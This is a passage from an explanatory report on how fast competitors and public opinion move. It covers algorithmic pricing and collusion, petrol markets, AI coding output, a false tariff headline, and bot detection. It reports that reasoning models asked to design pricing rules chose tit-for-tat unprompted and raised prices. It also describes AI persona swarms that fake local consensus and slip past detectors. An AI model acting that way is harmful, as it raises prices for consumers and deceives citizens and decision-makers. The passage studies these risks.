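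In their numerical example, two firms with no costs sell similar products. Each firm sells 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price, in arbitrary units. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges 1.00 and earns 0.75. A cartel would charge 2.00 for each product and earn 1.00 on each.

Now suppose the fast firm can react instantly (alpha is 1) and follows a fixed rule. As long as the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast firm charges 1.93. If the slow firm charges anything else, the fast firm switches to whatever price earns it the most that day. The demand formula then gives these results:

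| Slow firm charges | Fast firm charges | Slow firm earns | Fast firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1.93 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 2.14 | 1.38 | 0.18 | 1.43 |
| 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A slow firm that prices one hundredth below the target loses three-quarters of its profit. Its best alternative is to cut its price to 1.14, which earns it no more than meeting the target. The fast firm has set the target so that meeting it is just worthwhile for the slow firm, and it keeps almost all the gain. The fast firm earns more than half of what a cartel would, and the slow firm's customers pay more than a cartel would charge them. The slow firm hasn't agreed to anything and is only maximizing its profit on the day.

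The rule works only if the fast firm sticks to it. While the slow firm charges 2.15, the fast one could cut its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21, but the slow firm would then have no reason to keep charging 2.15. Brown and MacKay therefore include a second number, for commitment, which combines the chance that the fast firm keeps its rule into the next period with the weight it gives to future profits. Pricing software provides commitment almost by accident, because companies rarely reprogram it. With full commitment, the fast firm earns more than its half of the cartel's profits when alpha is above about 0.5, and the slow firm's price exceeds the cartel price when alpha is above about 0.8. Alpha is well above both levels when one firm reprices daily and the other hourly.

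The model assumes that demand arrives evenly, but an hour doesn't always bring in 1/24 of a day's sales. If the slow firm changes its prices at 6 p.m. and makes a fifth of its daily sales in the next hour, the fast firm's reaction covers only 80% of the day's sales, and 0.8 is a better figure for alpha than 0.96. A slow company can therefore reduce a rival's speed advantage without buying any software by changing its prices just before its busiest hour.

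The example also assumes that there are only two firms, and that the slow one understands the rule and considers only the current period. Brown and MacKay relax each assumption in turn. With ten slow rivals, prices still end up 18% above the competitive level. A slow firm that plans ahead can end up in the same position, but other outcomes also become possible. In another version, the slow firm knows nothing about its rival and nudges its price in whichever direction last raised its profit. Against a fast firm with a simpler rule, its price drifts up from 1.00 to 1.33 when alpha is 0.5 and to 1.73 when alpha is 1. In one simulation with alpha at 0.7, prices settled after about 20 periods, or about three weeks for a firm that reprices daily.

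All of this is theory, and Brown and MacKay leave it to later research whether companies use such rules, though the means to do so exist. In its 2023 case against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission noted that the company had estimated it could detect almost any online price change for thousands of popular products within hours. The FTC also asserted that Amazon reacts to these changes automatically. If an executive finds that rivals respond to every price cut within the hour but never undercut her company's price increases, she should at least ask whether her company still sets its own prices.

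### Petrol stations with and without the data

Petrol is the easiest product for testing these ideas because the fuel is nearly identical everywhere and prices change at least daily. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four measures, including the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met that test.

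Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the study used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted as a sign that headquarters was pushing the technology. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that, using this measure, adoption raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained much less. In places with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and not at all if only some did. After all had adopted, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

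This result fits the coercion model poorly, because in that model a single fast firm is enough. One possible reason is that German law makes stations' prices public, so a station without the software could still see every change and respond by hand, leaving the adopter only slightly faster. The result is easier to explain if software on both sides made price cuts pointless.

Melbourne's petrol market is a cleaner test of unequal speed. Australia's five major petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a platform that collected prices from all their stations every 15 or 30 minutes and shared them with the other subscribers. The competition regulator took them to court in 2014. In a settlement reached in December 2015, Coles, the largest of the five, gave up its subscription for five years, while the other four kept theirs. The platform then sent people out to record Coles's prices, so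 the other four could still see them, but Coles could no longer see theirs quickly.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened. Coles changed its prices less often and set them higher. Its margin rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents, an increase of roughly half over earlier levels. Coles's market share fell by 33% as drivers switched to cheaper stations, but the higher margin made up for the lost sales and its daily profit rose by 4%. Its rivals' profits rose by 38–77%. Byrne and colleagues argue that not knowing its rivals' prices committed Coles to its own, so the rivals could safely raise theirs.

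A company deciding whether to pay for speed could misjudge these results by looking at only one measure. Market share alone would have made the change look disastrous for Coles, profit alone would have made it look mostly harmless, and neither would have shown how much more the informed rivals gained. The results also don't show that lacking the data is always profitable. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) reports follow-up work by the same team suggesting that prices might fall if more than one retailer lacked the data.

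### Faster output outside pricing

A price takes effect the moment a company publishes it. Most other moves pass through several human stages before a customer notices them, and AI has sped those stages up far less. The difference is easy to see in software because developers leave a record at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

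| Measure | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. After the code was written, someone still had to review it, combine it with other people's and decide to release it. By the study's estimates, AI output is a poor substitute for that human effort, so writing more code does little once the reviewers are busy.

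Customers noticed even less. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number rose overall, sharply on two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps were bad or users hadn't found them yet. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is some rivals' most important work.

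A monitoring system that tracks a software rival's commits would therefore show that the rival's output had nearly tripled, but a company that had expected ten releases from the rival this year should prepare for about 13. The company would do better to track releases, and better still to track whether its own customers start using them.

The opposite has happened in mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later the same day, as the computer scientist Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The gap was about four hours, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). On 26 October, both companies had also announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old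 assumption about how hard certain problems are (Novaknown, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI*, 2026).

Nothing published shows that the first release prompted the second, so the four hours between them can't be treated as a response time. The two proofs differ in some key steps and reach different bounds, which suggests that OpenAI already had its own well under way. If it was already finished, the first release could at most have changed the day OpenAI published. The two dates do show how small a lead can be when two companies have similar models and the product needs few steps that depend on people. A computer can check a proof, and nobody has to be persuaded to install it. Rivals come closest to AI speed in this kind of work, where watching them helps less than having one's own result ready.

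### Choosing whether to match, ignore or move first

Suppose the retailer sells 40 of the coffee machines a day at £199, and each one costs it £150. When the rival cuts its price to £179, the retailer's sales manager starts by estimating what each possible response would bring in.

| Response | Sales a day | Margin on each | Gross profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at £199 | 25 | £49 | £1,225 |
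| Drop to £185 | 36 | £35 | £1,260 |
| Match at £179 | 40 | £29 | £1,160 |

The retailer earned £1,960 a day before the cut, and none of the three responses restores that income. Matching fully is the worst of them. It would beat holding the price only if the retailer expected to keep fewer than 24 of its 40 daily sales, because 24 sales at the old margin earn slightly more than 40 at the new one. Managers can find this break-even share for any product by dividing the new margin by the old one, which here gives £29/£49, or 59%. A company with thinner margins should accept a larger loss of sales before it matches.

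The same table can be used to calculate the cost of delay. If holding is only £35 a day worse than the best response, a company that takes 20 hours to decide loses about £29, which is no reason to wake anyone. But if customers compare prices closely and only ten would still buy at £199, holding would earn £490 a day, matching would earn £670 more, and the 20 hours would cost about £560. Across 50 products, that loss could justify an on-call manager. A company should do this calculation for its main product groups before it buys faster software, because the answer depends far more on how readily customers switch than on how fast the rival is.

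This calculation leaves out two things that can reverse its result. First, customers who leave may not come back. A shopper who buys one coffee machine elsewhere costs the retailer £49, but a business customer who moves a five-year contract costs it five years of margin, so a company that sells contracts should match sooner. Second, the rival may respond to a match by cutting its price again. If the retailer matches at £179, the rival cuts to £169 and the retailer follows, the retailer's margin falls to £19, and both are worse off than if the retailer had stopped at £185. If the rival has usually ended its promotions within days when nobody followed, the retailer loses little by waiting.

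Most competitor moves outside pricing only need to be recorded. A rival's announcement, hiring spree or burst of coding has not yet reached customers, and some of it never will. The company can decide in advance what would make it reconsider whether to respond, such as the product going on sale or three of its own customers mentioning it. Until then, another press release from the rival shouldn't trigger a new alert.

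Moving first makes sense when a rival's next step is easy to predict and coming second is expensive. Suppose a retailer's competitor has started its summer sale in the first week of July in four of the last five years. Starting a week earlier would cost the retailer £10,000 in margin, and starting after the competitor would cost it £20,000 in lost sales. With an 80% chance that the sale goes ahead, waiting would cost an expected £16,000, so the retailer should go first. If the chance were below 50%, it should wait. Preparing without acting often costs even less. A company can have prices, stock and approval ready in June and decide on the day. A laboratory with a finished proof can do much the same.

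### The legal risk in automatic matching

A promise to match any price can weaken competition, even though it looks fiercely competitive. If a retailer's software matches every cut within an hour, a rival that cuts its price gets one hour of extra sales and then a lower margin for as long as the cut lasts, so it soon stops cutting. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, instant price matching between two similar firms leads to the same price a cartel would choose.

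Pricing tools can push sellers in this direction. Hillenbrand and colleagues had people design pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, then let the rules compete over 50 rounds. Most of the features copied from real products raised prices, including ready-made strategies and warnings about price wars. Prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule, which copies the other side's last move. When language models designed the rules instead, reasoning models reached prices well above those reached by people, and many chose tit-for-tat unprompted. A company that asks an AI agent to write its matching rule may therefore get one that softens competition, even if nobody there intended it.

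Whether that breaks the law depends mainly on how the coordination came about. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that competition law in most countries prohibited agreements between companies, but not a company's decision to adopt pricing software on its own, even if prices rose as a result. The legal risk is much greater when competitors share a supplier. Software that collects data from several rivals and recommends prices to each can act as the hub of a cartel whose members never speak to one another. US tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which sells such software to landlords. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) quotes a RealPage executive who was asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents and answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." Petrol retailers in California face a similar class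 action over software from Kalibrate. They deny wrongdoing, and no court has yet ruled, according to CBT News' *Gas companies are lying about price increases*.

Competitors can also use fast public prices to signal to each other. The Australian regulator alleged that petrol retailers used the Informed Sources platform to propose a price rise, watch how the others responded, and withdraw it if too few followed. The case ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegation. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports later research on seven years of Melbourne data, which found that retailers did use the platform to coordinate and that margins rose by about 30%.

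A company that wants to match prices automatically can lower its risk by using only prices that any shopper could see and refusing software that pools competitors' confidential data. It can also record its own reasons for each rule, such as margin and stock, and set a floor and a ceiling on every price. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing software on simulated markets before companies use it, and a company can run the same test on its own software. If the software responds to a simulated rival's price cut immediately, then returns to a high price as soon as the rival gives up, lawyers should review the rule before the company uses it with customers. Some companies may also prefer to limit how often their prices change, which costs them little in markets where a day's delay loses only £35, as with the coffee machine.

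## Reading public discourse that changes within hours

Public opinion can't be looked up the way a competitor's price can, so companies, parties and ministries try to track it through social listening, which means automatically collecting public posts and classifying what people say. The software can chart the results within minutes. But it counts posts, and a decision-maker who mistakes posts for public opinion may respond quickly to a view that few people hold.

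### How posts become a chart

Suppose a supermarket chain shortens its return period and wants to know how customers react. Its software collects posts that mention the chain, including common misspellings of its name. The software has little access to private groups and messaging apps, so the results overrepresent platforms where people post publicly.

The software then groups the posts by topic. A language model turns each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software groups posts whose lists are similar. "Can't return my kettle" and "28 days is a joke" end up in the same group although they share no words. When a group grows much faster than usual, the software sends an alert.

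Next, a classifier labels each post as positive, negative or neutral. Sarcasm still causes mistakes, but a more common problem is that the label describes a post's tone without showing what the tone is aimed at. "The people moaning about this are idiots" is a negative post from someone on the chain's side. A manager who wants to know what people think of the returns policy should have the software classify their position on that policy instead of their tone.

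Bot detection usually comes last. Carter (2025), in *Bots and AI propelled Cracker Barrel backlash*, lists the usual signs: duplicate messages, repeated posts, and activity almost around the clock. A real person can show all of these signs, such as an angry customer who is home sick. The detector combines the signs into a score, and someone sets the score above which an account counts as bot-like.

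### Why people who post are not the public

Even if the classifier were perfect and there were no bots, the posts would give the supermarket a distorted picture of customer opinion, because annoyed people post more. Suppose the chain has 100,000 customers and 5% of them dislike the new policy. If one in ten of those 5,000 customers writes a post about it, there will be 500 hostile posts. If one in 200 of the other 95,000 customers writes one, there will be 475 more posts. More than half of the posts would then be hostile, although 95% of customers don't mind the policy.

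Internet access adds a further distortion. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. They warn journalists, election monitors and policymakers against taking agreement among connected people for national opinion. They add that the connected minority includes many of the journalists, civil servants and politicians who set the agenda, and that their posts feed radio talk shows. Online posts can therefore give a fair idea of what radio hosts will discuss the next day, even when they are poor evidence of national opinion.

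### A false headline that lasted half an hour

US share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs when, on the morning of 7 April 2025, a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide". The timeline below combines Czopek's (2025) reconstruction in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* with market figures from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

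| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Hassett gives his noncommittal answer on Fox News |
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with almost 700 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for all countries except China |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers, posts the same line |
| 10:14 | The news site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear; at about the same time, CNBC repeats the claim on air |
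| 10:18 | The S&P 500 has gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls the story fake news |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion |

Prices moved about two minutes before the first known post, so monitoring social media could not have given anyone a head start. Hammer Capital later wrote that trading desks had circulated the headline at 10:09, and nobody has established where they got it. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement". Traders were buying because of the headline, and the account took their buying as confirmation, so the headline and the buying seemed to support each other but had the same unknown origin.

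The White House got a denial on air 22 minutes after the first post, which is quick for any government, but the index had peaked a quarter of an hour earlier. ForexLive responded sooner, at 10:14, by saying only that it didn't know where the story came from. An AI agent could have helped by comparing the supposed quotation with the recording of the interview, which had been public since 8:30. Software can do that in a minute or so.

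Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for all countries except China, almost exactly what the false headline had described. The recording could show whether Hassett had made the remark, but not whether Trump would pause tariffs. An importer who took the denial as proof that no pause was coming would have planned on a false assumption.

False headlines moved markets before language models existed. In 2013, a post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account falsely reporting explosions at the White House knocked almost 150 points off the Dow Jones index (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock*).

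### Outages and a second day of guessing

Rumours had more time to grow in November 2026, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the software company Workday and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) all had outages within about a week. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the explanations, which had little in common. Chase blamed an internal software bug, the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that disrupted old equipment, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. No evidence pointed to a coordinated attack.

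| When | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 13 November | The FAA grounds flights nationwide for four hours, and people online blame an AI tool; Workday also fails |
| Second day of Microsoft's outage, the same week | Speculative posts nearly triple once the outage has passed 12 hours |
| Monday 16 November | Chase customers lose access to their accounts and United delays flights; the homeland security secretary suggests that AI systems that write code may be contributing |
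| Tuesday 17 November | The day on which a viral rumour has promised a global blackout; the House minority leader says he wants briefings for lawmakers |
| Thursday 19 November | The news site Axios publishes an analysis of the posts |

The blackout rumoured for 17 November did not happen. The rumour apparently grew out of a nationwide alert test that the US emergency agency had scheduled for that afternoon, which anonymous cryptocurrency accounts turned into a warning that bank balances would drop to zero. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) traces the rumour from X to French and Russian short videos and then to Facebook, where one clip drew more than 57,000 likes.

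The Axios analysis *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) used data from PeakMetrics, which sells social media monitoring. Bot-like accounts wrote 34% of the Workday posts that promoted a conspiracy theory and 27% of the other Workday posts. They wrote 26% of the conspiracy posts about Microsoft, 28% of those about Chase and 31% of those about Bank of America. Sabin gives a comparison with ordinary posts only for Workday, so for the other three companies we can't tell whether bots were more common in conspiracy posts than in other posts about the outages.

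The seven-point gap for Workday is also smaller than it sounds. On the second day of Microsoft's outage, nearly one post in five offered an alternative explanation. If the share for Workday was a similar 20%, deleting every bot-like post would have lowered it to about 18%. Most of the speculation came from accounts that the detector classified as human, and some U.S. senators and cabinet members speculated under their own names.

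Time without an explanation probably mattered more. Sabin attributes the second-day tripling to Microsoft's silence about the cause. This is plausible, though a longer outage also affects more people and attracts more press coverage. A company in this position has about half a day before guesses multiply, which is enough time to publish a short statement of what it knows but often not enough to find the fault.

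### Eight days over a logo

Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, had more time than Microsoft or the White House. On 19 August 2025 it introduced a plainer logo that removed "Uncle Herschel", the man in overalls leaning on a barrel.

| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The new logo appears, and activist and meme accounts call it "woke" within hours |
| 21 August | The controversy reaches its highest visibility |
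| Three days after the backlash began | The company hires consultants to study the online conversation |
| Eight days after the change | The company restores the old logo |
| September | It suspends its plan to remodel restaurants |
| 6 November | Its shares are down about 32% for the year |
| 9 December | It reports lower quarterly sales and cuts its forecast |
| 2 December 2026 | It reports that sales are growing again |

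PeakMetrics sampled 52,000 of the first day's posts on X and classed 44.5% of them as bot-like, compared with the 20 to 30% it usually finds. Among posts calling for a boycott the share was 49%, but there were only about 1,000 of these, or 2% of the sample, according to Gizmodo's *Cracker Barrel Outrage Was Almost Certainly Driven by Bots, Researchers Say*. Over the whole period to 5 September, PeakMetrics classed 24% of some two million posts as bot-like, which is within its usual range. The other one and a half million or so came from accounts that looked human.

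Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel put the share of online criticism fuelled by fake accounts at 32 to 37% in the days after the announcement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in investingLive's *Bots create a viral narrative that shapes opinions of real people* (2025). This differs from PeakMetrics' figure but doesn't contradict it, because the consultants counted criticism while PeakMetrics counted all mentions, and the two used different periods and detectors. A bot share therefore means little unless it is reported with these details.

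Gizmodo concluded that companies might ignore such episodes, since bots don't eat at restaurants. But visits to Cracker Barrel were 1% lower than a year earlier in the first half of August and about 9% lower for the rest of the quarter, which ended on 31 October, according to Customer Experience Dive. Restaurant sales at comparable sites fell 4.7% over the quarter and gift shop sales 8.5%, as Durbin and Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Cracker Barrel slashes forecast as Uncle Herschel fallout continues despite logo reinstatement*. Total revenue fell 5.7%, and the shares dropped by more than 10% in after-hours trading.

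About nine of the eleven weeks of weak traffic came after the old logo returned, so the reversal did not quickly win customers back. Bloomberg Law's *Cracker Barrel Stock Tumbles and CEO Is in Hot Seat* (2025) reports that the shares kept falling for two months, although the 32% also includes any gains or losses before August. Nobody can tell from these figures how customers would have behaved if the company had kept the new logo. Some customers also objected to the remodelled restaurants, and others may have disliked the reversal.

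A year later, comparable restaurant sales were up 5.8% from the year before and gift shop sales were up 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Cracker Barrel Raises Fiscal 2027 Targets After Sales Gain* (2026). Over the two years, that left restaurant sales about 1% above their level before the dispute and gift shop sales 3% below it, before allowing for higher prices. The company had by then changed its chief executive, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cracker Barrel's Turnaround Gains Real Traction in Q1 2027* (2026) attributes the recovery to spending on food, staffing and the restaurants.

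PeakMetrics says bots did not start the dissatisfaction but "manufactured its scale". Carter explains more usefully how that might work. Bots can push a story until it trends, and then large real accounts take it up, in this case those of a US senator and Donald Trump. After that, how the story began no longer matters. The sales figures fit this explanation, but they fit equally well a simpler one in which regular customers disliked the change and would have heard about it anyway.

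### Correcting a bot share for detector error

A bot detector makes the same two kinds of mistake as a filter for competitor alerts, so the share of posts it flags is not the share that bots wrote. Sensitivity here is the proportion of bot posts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of human posts that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is the sum of the bots it catches and the people it wrongly accuses. Solving for the true share gives

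true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If PeakMetrics' detector catches 80% of bot posts and wrongly flags 10% of human posts, then 44.5% flagged implies a true bot share of about 49% ((44.5 − 10)/(80 − 10)). In every 1,000 posts, 493 would be from bots and 507 from people, and the detector would flag 394 of the bot posts and 51 of the human posts, or 445 in all. If it wrongly flags 20% of human posts, the true share falls to about 41% ((44.5 − 20)/(80 − 20)).

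| False-positive rate (sensitivity 80%) | True share on the first day (44.5% flagged) | True share to 5 September (24% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 20% |
| 20% | 41% | 7% |

The first-day figure is still fairly reliable after allowing for false positives, but the later one isn't. When the detector flags few posts, most of them may be false alarms. If its false-positive rate is 20%, bots wrote only one post in 15 over the longer period. At that rate, the company's usual figure of 20 to 30% would correspond to a true share of between zero and 17%. Comparing a figure with the usual level is therefore safer than relying on any single figure, provided the detector makes the same mistakes in quiet weeks as in busy ones.

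The detector may not make errors at the same rate in both groups. People in an argument post more often and copy one another's slogans, which makes them look more like bots. This could account for the entire Workday result. If the detector catches 80% of bots but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary posters and 20% of people who spread conspiracy theories, the corrected share of bots falls from 27% to 24% in the first group and from 34% to 23% in the second, which eliminates the gap. Equal error rates would instead widen the gap from seven points to ten or more.

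A detector's sensitivity matters even more once bots get better at passing for people. If it catches only half of the bots' posts and still flags 10% of people's, a result of 44.5% flagged means bots wrote 86% of all posts. An executive who doesn't know the sensitivity of her supplier's detector can't tell whether bots wrote 86% of the posts or 41%. A larger sample wouldn't help, because with 52,000 posts the random error is already less than half a percentage point either way.

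A company can run the detector on the accounts of 500 customers it knows to be real. If the detector flags 75 of them, its false-positive rate for that company's customers is about 15%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because confirmed bots tend to be the clumsy ones.

The companies that publish bot shares also sell monitoring. PeakMetrics ends its report on Cracker Barrel by arguing that tools that track volume and sentiment "are no longer enough", and the Axios figures come from the same company. The numbers may still be right, but a company that sells monitoring has little reason to publicise a dispute in which the bot share was normal. Before paying for an alert, a buyer should ask for both error rates and for the bot share on an ordinary day.

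### AI personas that could imitate a consensus

Most of PeakMetrics' evidence for the "AI-driven" bots it describes in the Cracker Barrel case is copied text, which programs could post long before language models existed. Seventy percent of the boycott posts used identical phrasing, and some accounts repeated the same message 10 to 20 times. People were copying the phrasing too, since the detector flagged only 49% of the boycott posts as automated, leaving at least a fifth that used the shared phrasing but were not flagged.

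People can use language models to present one message as the separate views of many people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue a shared aim while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

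Suppose an opponent of a new bus lane runs 300 such personas in 30 neighbourhood groups. For two months the personas discuss lost cats and school places. When the council publishes its plan, a persona posing as a retired nurse worries about ambulances in one group, and another posing as a shopkeeper worries about deliveries in a second. Other personas like the posts and say they had the same worry. Residents see seemingly unconnected people agreeing, and many adjust their views to what their neighbours appear to think. The council's social media monitoring software shows opposition in 30 communities, from 300 accounts with ordinary histories.

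Such a campaign would be hard to detect because its personas write differently and keep different hours, which leaves fewer matches for detectors to find. Detectors treat matching text or posting times as a sign of coordination, since independent people seldom match so closely. But real campaigners often act at the same time with the same slogan. Schroeder and colleagues expect that real users will sometimes be mistaken for bots, and that some people will make the accusation deliberately to discredit critics. When a minister dismisses real constituents as bots, the dismissal gives them a better story than their original complaint did.

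Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, documented at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real users' posts about US elections. The accounts took on conservative personas and had written more than 130,000 posts since March of that year. Each averaged about 190 posts in half a year, or roughly one a day, so posting frequency alone would not have exposed them.

Adaptive swarms are still a forecast. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy: people using AI to write content, synthetic personas directed by people, agents that adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. The network in *Digital Yard Signs* fits the second level. The researchers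 expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones, with real influencers or activists choosing and posting what a model has drafted. Bot detectors would be of little use against such operations, because the accounts belong to people.

Reaching users is also easier than changing their minds. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result and respond that people ran the campaign by hand and that it also aimed to spread distrust. They add that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. No one knows whether swarms could do the same to users who are scrolling past. Swarms could mislead a decision-maker much more easily, because their posts would alter a chart of online discussion even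 if they changed no one's opinion.

### Kazakhstan's shorter response times

Kazakhstan's government has routinely used social listening since President Tokayev began promoting a "Listening State" in 2019. *Public opinion monitoring technologies*, by Smailova, Kuzembayeva and colleagues, examines 72 policy episodes from 2020 to 2024 and counts the days in each from the first identifiable sign of public concern, such as a spike in posts, to the government's response.

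| Year | Average days to a response | Uses of sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37 | 9 |
| 2021 | 32 | 11 |
| 2022 | 28 | 14 |
| 2023 | 21 | 17 |
| 2024 | 18 | 19 |

The response time halved as the use of sentiment analysis doubled, and Smailova and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between how often the government used such tools and how fast it acted. They rightly call this only a correlation. The calendar year predicts the yearly averages just as well as the number of uses does, and anything else that changed steadily over the period would fit too, such as the end of the pandemic or officials' growing experience with digital services. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It mentions 189 instances of monitoring over the five years, but its yearly figures for surveys, social media monitoring and sentiment analysis alone add up to 251.

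The study counts both public statements and new laws as responses, so a government could halve its measured response time by issuing statements sooner. The study codes symbolic and substantive responses separately but doesn't give yearly averages for each.

The government increased its social media monitoring from 18 uses to 30, while surveys, which can represent the whole population, stayed at 10 to 13 a year. A study of one Kazakh monitoring system reported accuracy of 95 to 99%. But at 95%, a system would flag a complaint in almost 7% of posts when it actually appears in 2%, so most of the flags would be false alarms, as with the competitor alerts.

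Smailova and colleagues found that central offices, particularly the presidential administration, control the tools most closely tied to fast decisions. They call the result "data-responsive authoritarianism", in which the state reacts to complaints without sharing power, and they warn that the same software can identify dissent and help suppress it. They did not measure whether citizens felt free to speak openly. If people fear being monitored, the angriest may post nothing, so a lack of angry posts would not show that the public is content.

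### Checks before calling a surge public opinion

The supermarket with the new returns policy can test a surge in several ways before treating it as the view of its customers. The tests differ in how long they take and what can distort them.

| Check | Time needed | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the usual level | Minutes | Too short a comparison period |
| Look for spread across platforms | About an hour | The same people on several platforms, or AI personas |
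| Count calls and complaints | A few hours | An organised campaign by real customers |
| Survey about 400 customers | About a day | Few replies, leading questions |
| Compare sales with the forecast | Several days | Weather, promotions, chance |

The choice of comparison period can reverse the conclusion. Americans sent the outage tracker Downdetector nearly 6 million problem reports in the week to 16 November 2026, the most in a year. But the 30 days to the same point included three major outages, compared with a typical five, as Walker reports. The supermarket should compare its posts with both an ordinary week and its last few policy changes, and it should count accounts as well as posts. If 1,500 accounts wrote 6,000 posts, and 50 of those accounts wrote 1,800 of them, those 50 produced 30% of the surge.

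A complaint's spread across platforms is informative only if the platforms have different users. Gizmodo reports that the monitoring organisation Open Measures found similar complaints about Cracker Barrel on Truth Social, Gab, 4chan and Rumble. Their users' politics overlap a good deal, so the complaints on the four platforms were not four independent pieces of evidence. The same complaint in a gardening forum and a local parents' group would be stronger evidence, at least until AI personas become common in such places.

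Calls are harder to fake, because a caller can give an order number. If the supermarket normally gets 120 calls a day, five of them about returns, and today gets 140 with 22 about returns, some real customers are unhappy. They are still few, and it may be more useful to learn why they called than to count them. Perhaps most of them bought Christmas presents early and would be satisfied with a later return deadline in December.

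A quick survey reaches people who would never post or call. It should ask whether customers have heard of the change before describing it to them. If 48 of 400 have heard of it and 19 of those dislike it, about 5% of customers are both aware and unhappy, with a margin of error of two points either way. People who answer surveys aren't typical either, but they didn't respond because they were angry about returns. Asking language models to answer as customers would be even quicker, but it would measure the models rather than the customers.

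Sales are the best evidence of what customers do, but they take the longest to interpret. If the number of shoppers on any one day usually differs from the forecast by about 8%, the chance variation in a four-day average is about 4%. A real fall of 9%, the size of Cracker Barrel's, would stand out in that average, while a fall of 3% would take about four weeks to confirm. Cracker Barrel could therefore have seen a 9% fall in its own sales data before it restored the logo, if the fall began immediately.

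None of these checks would have helped on the morning of the tariff headline, which spread and collapsed within 33 minutes. The fastest way to check a claim about what one person said is to find the recording or call the person's office. Until one of those succeeds, the honest way to describe the claim is as unconfirmed.

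## Testing opinion quickly with simulated respondents

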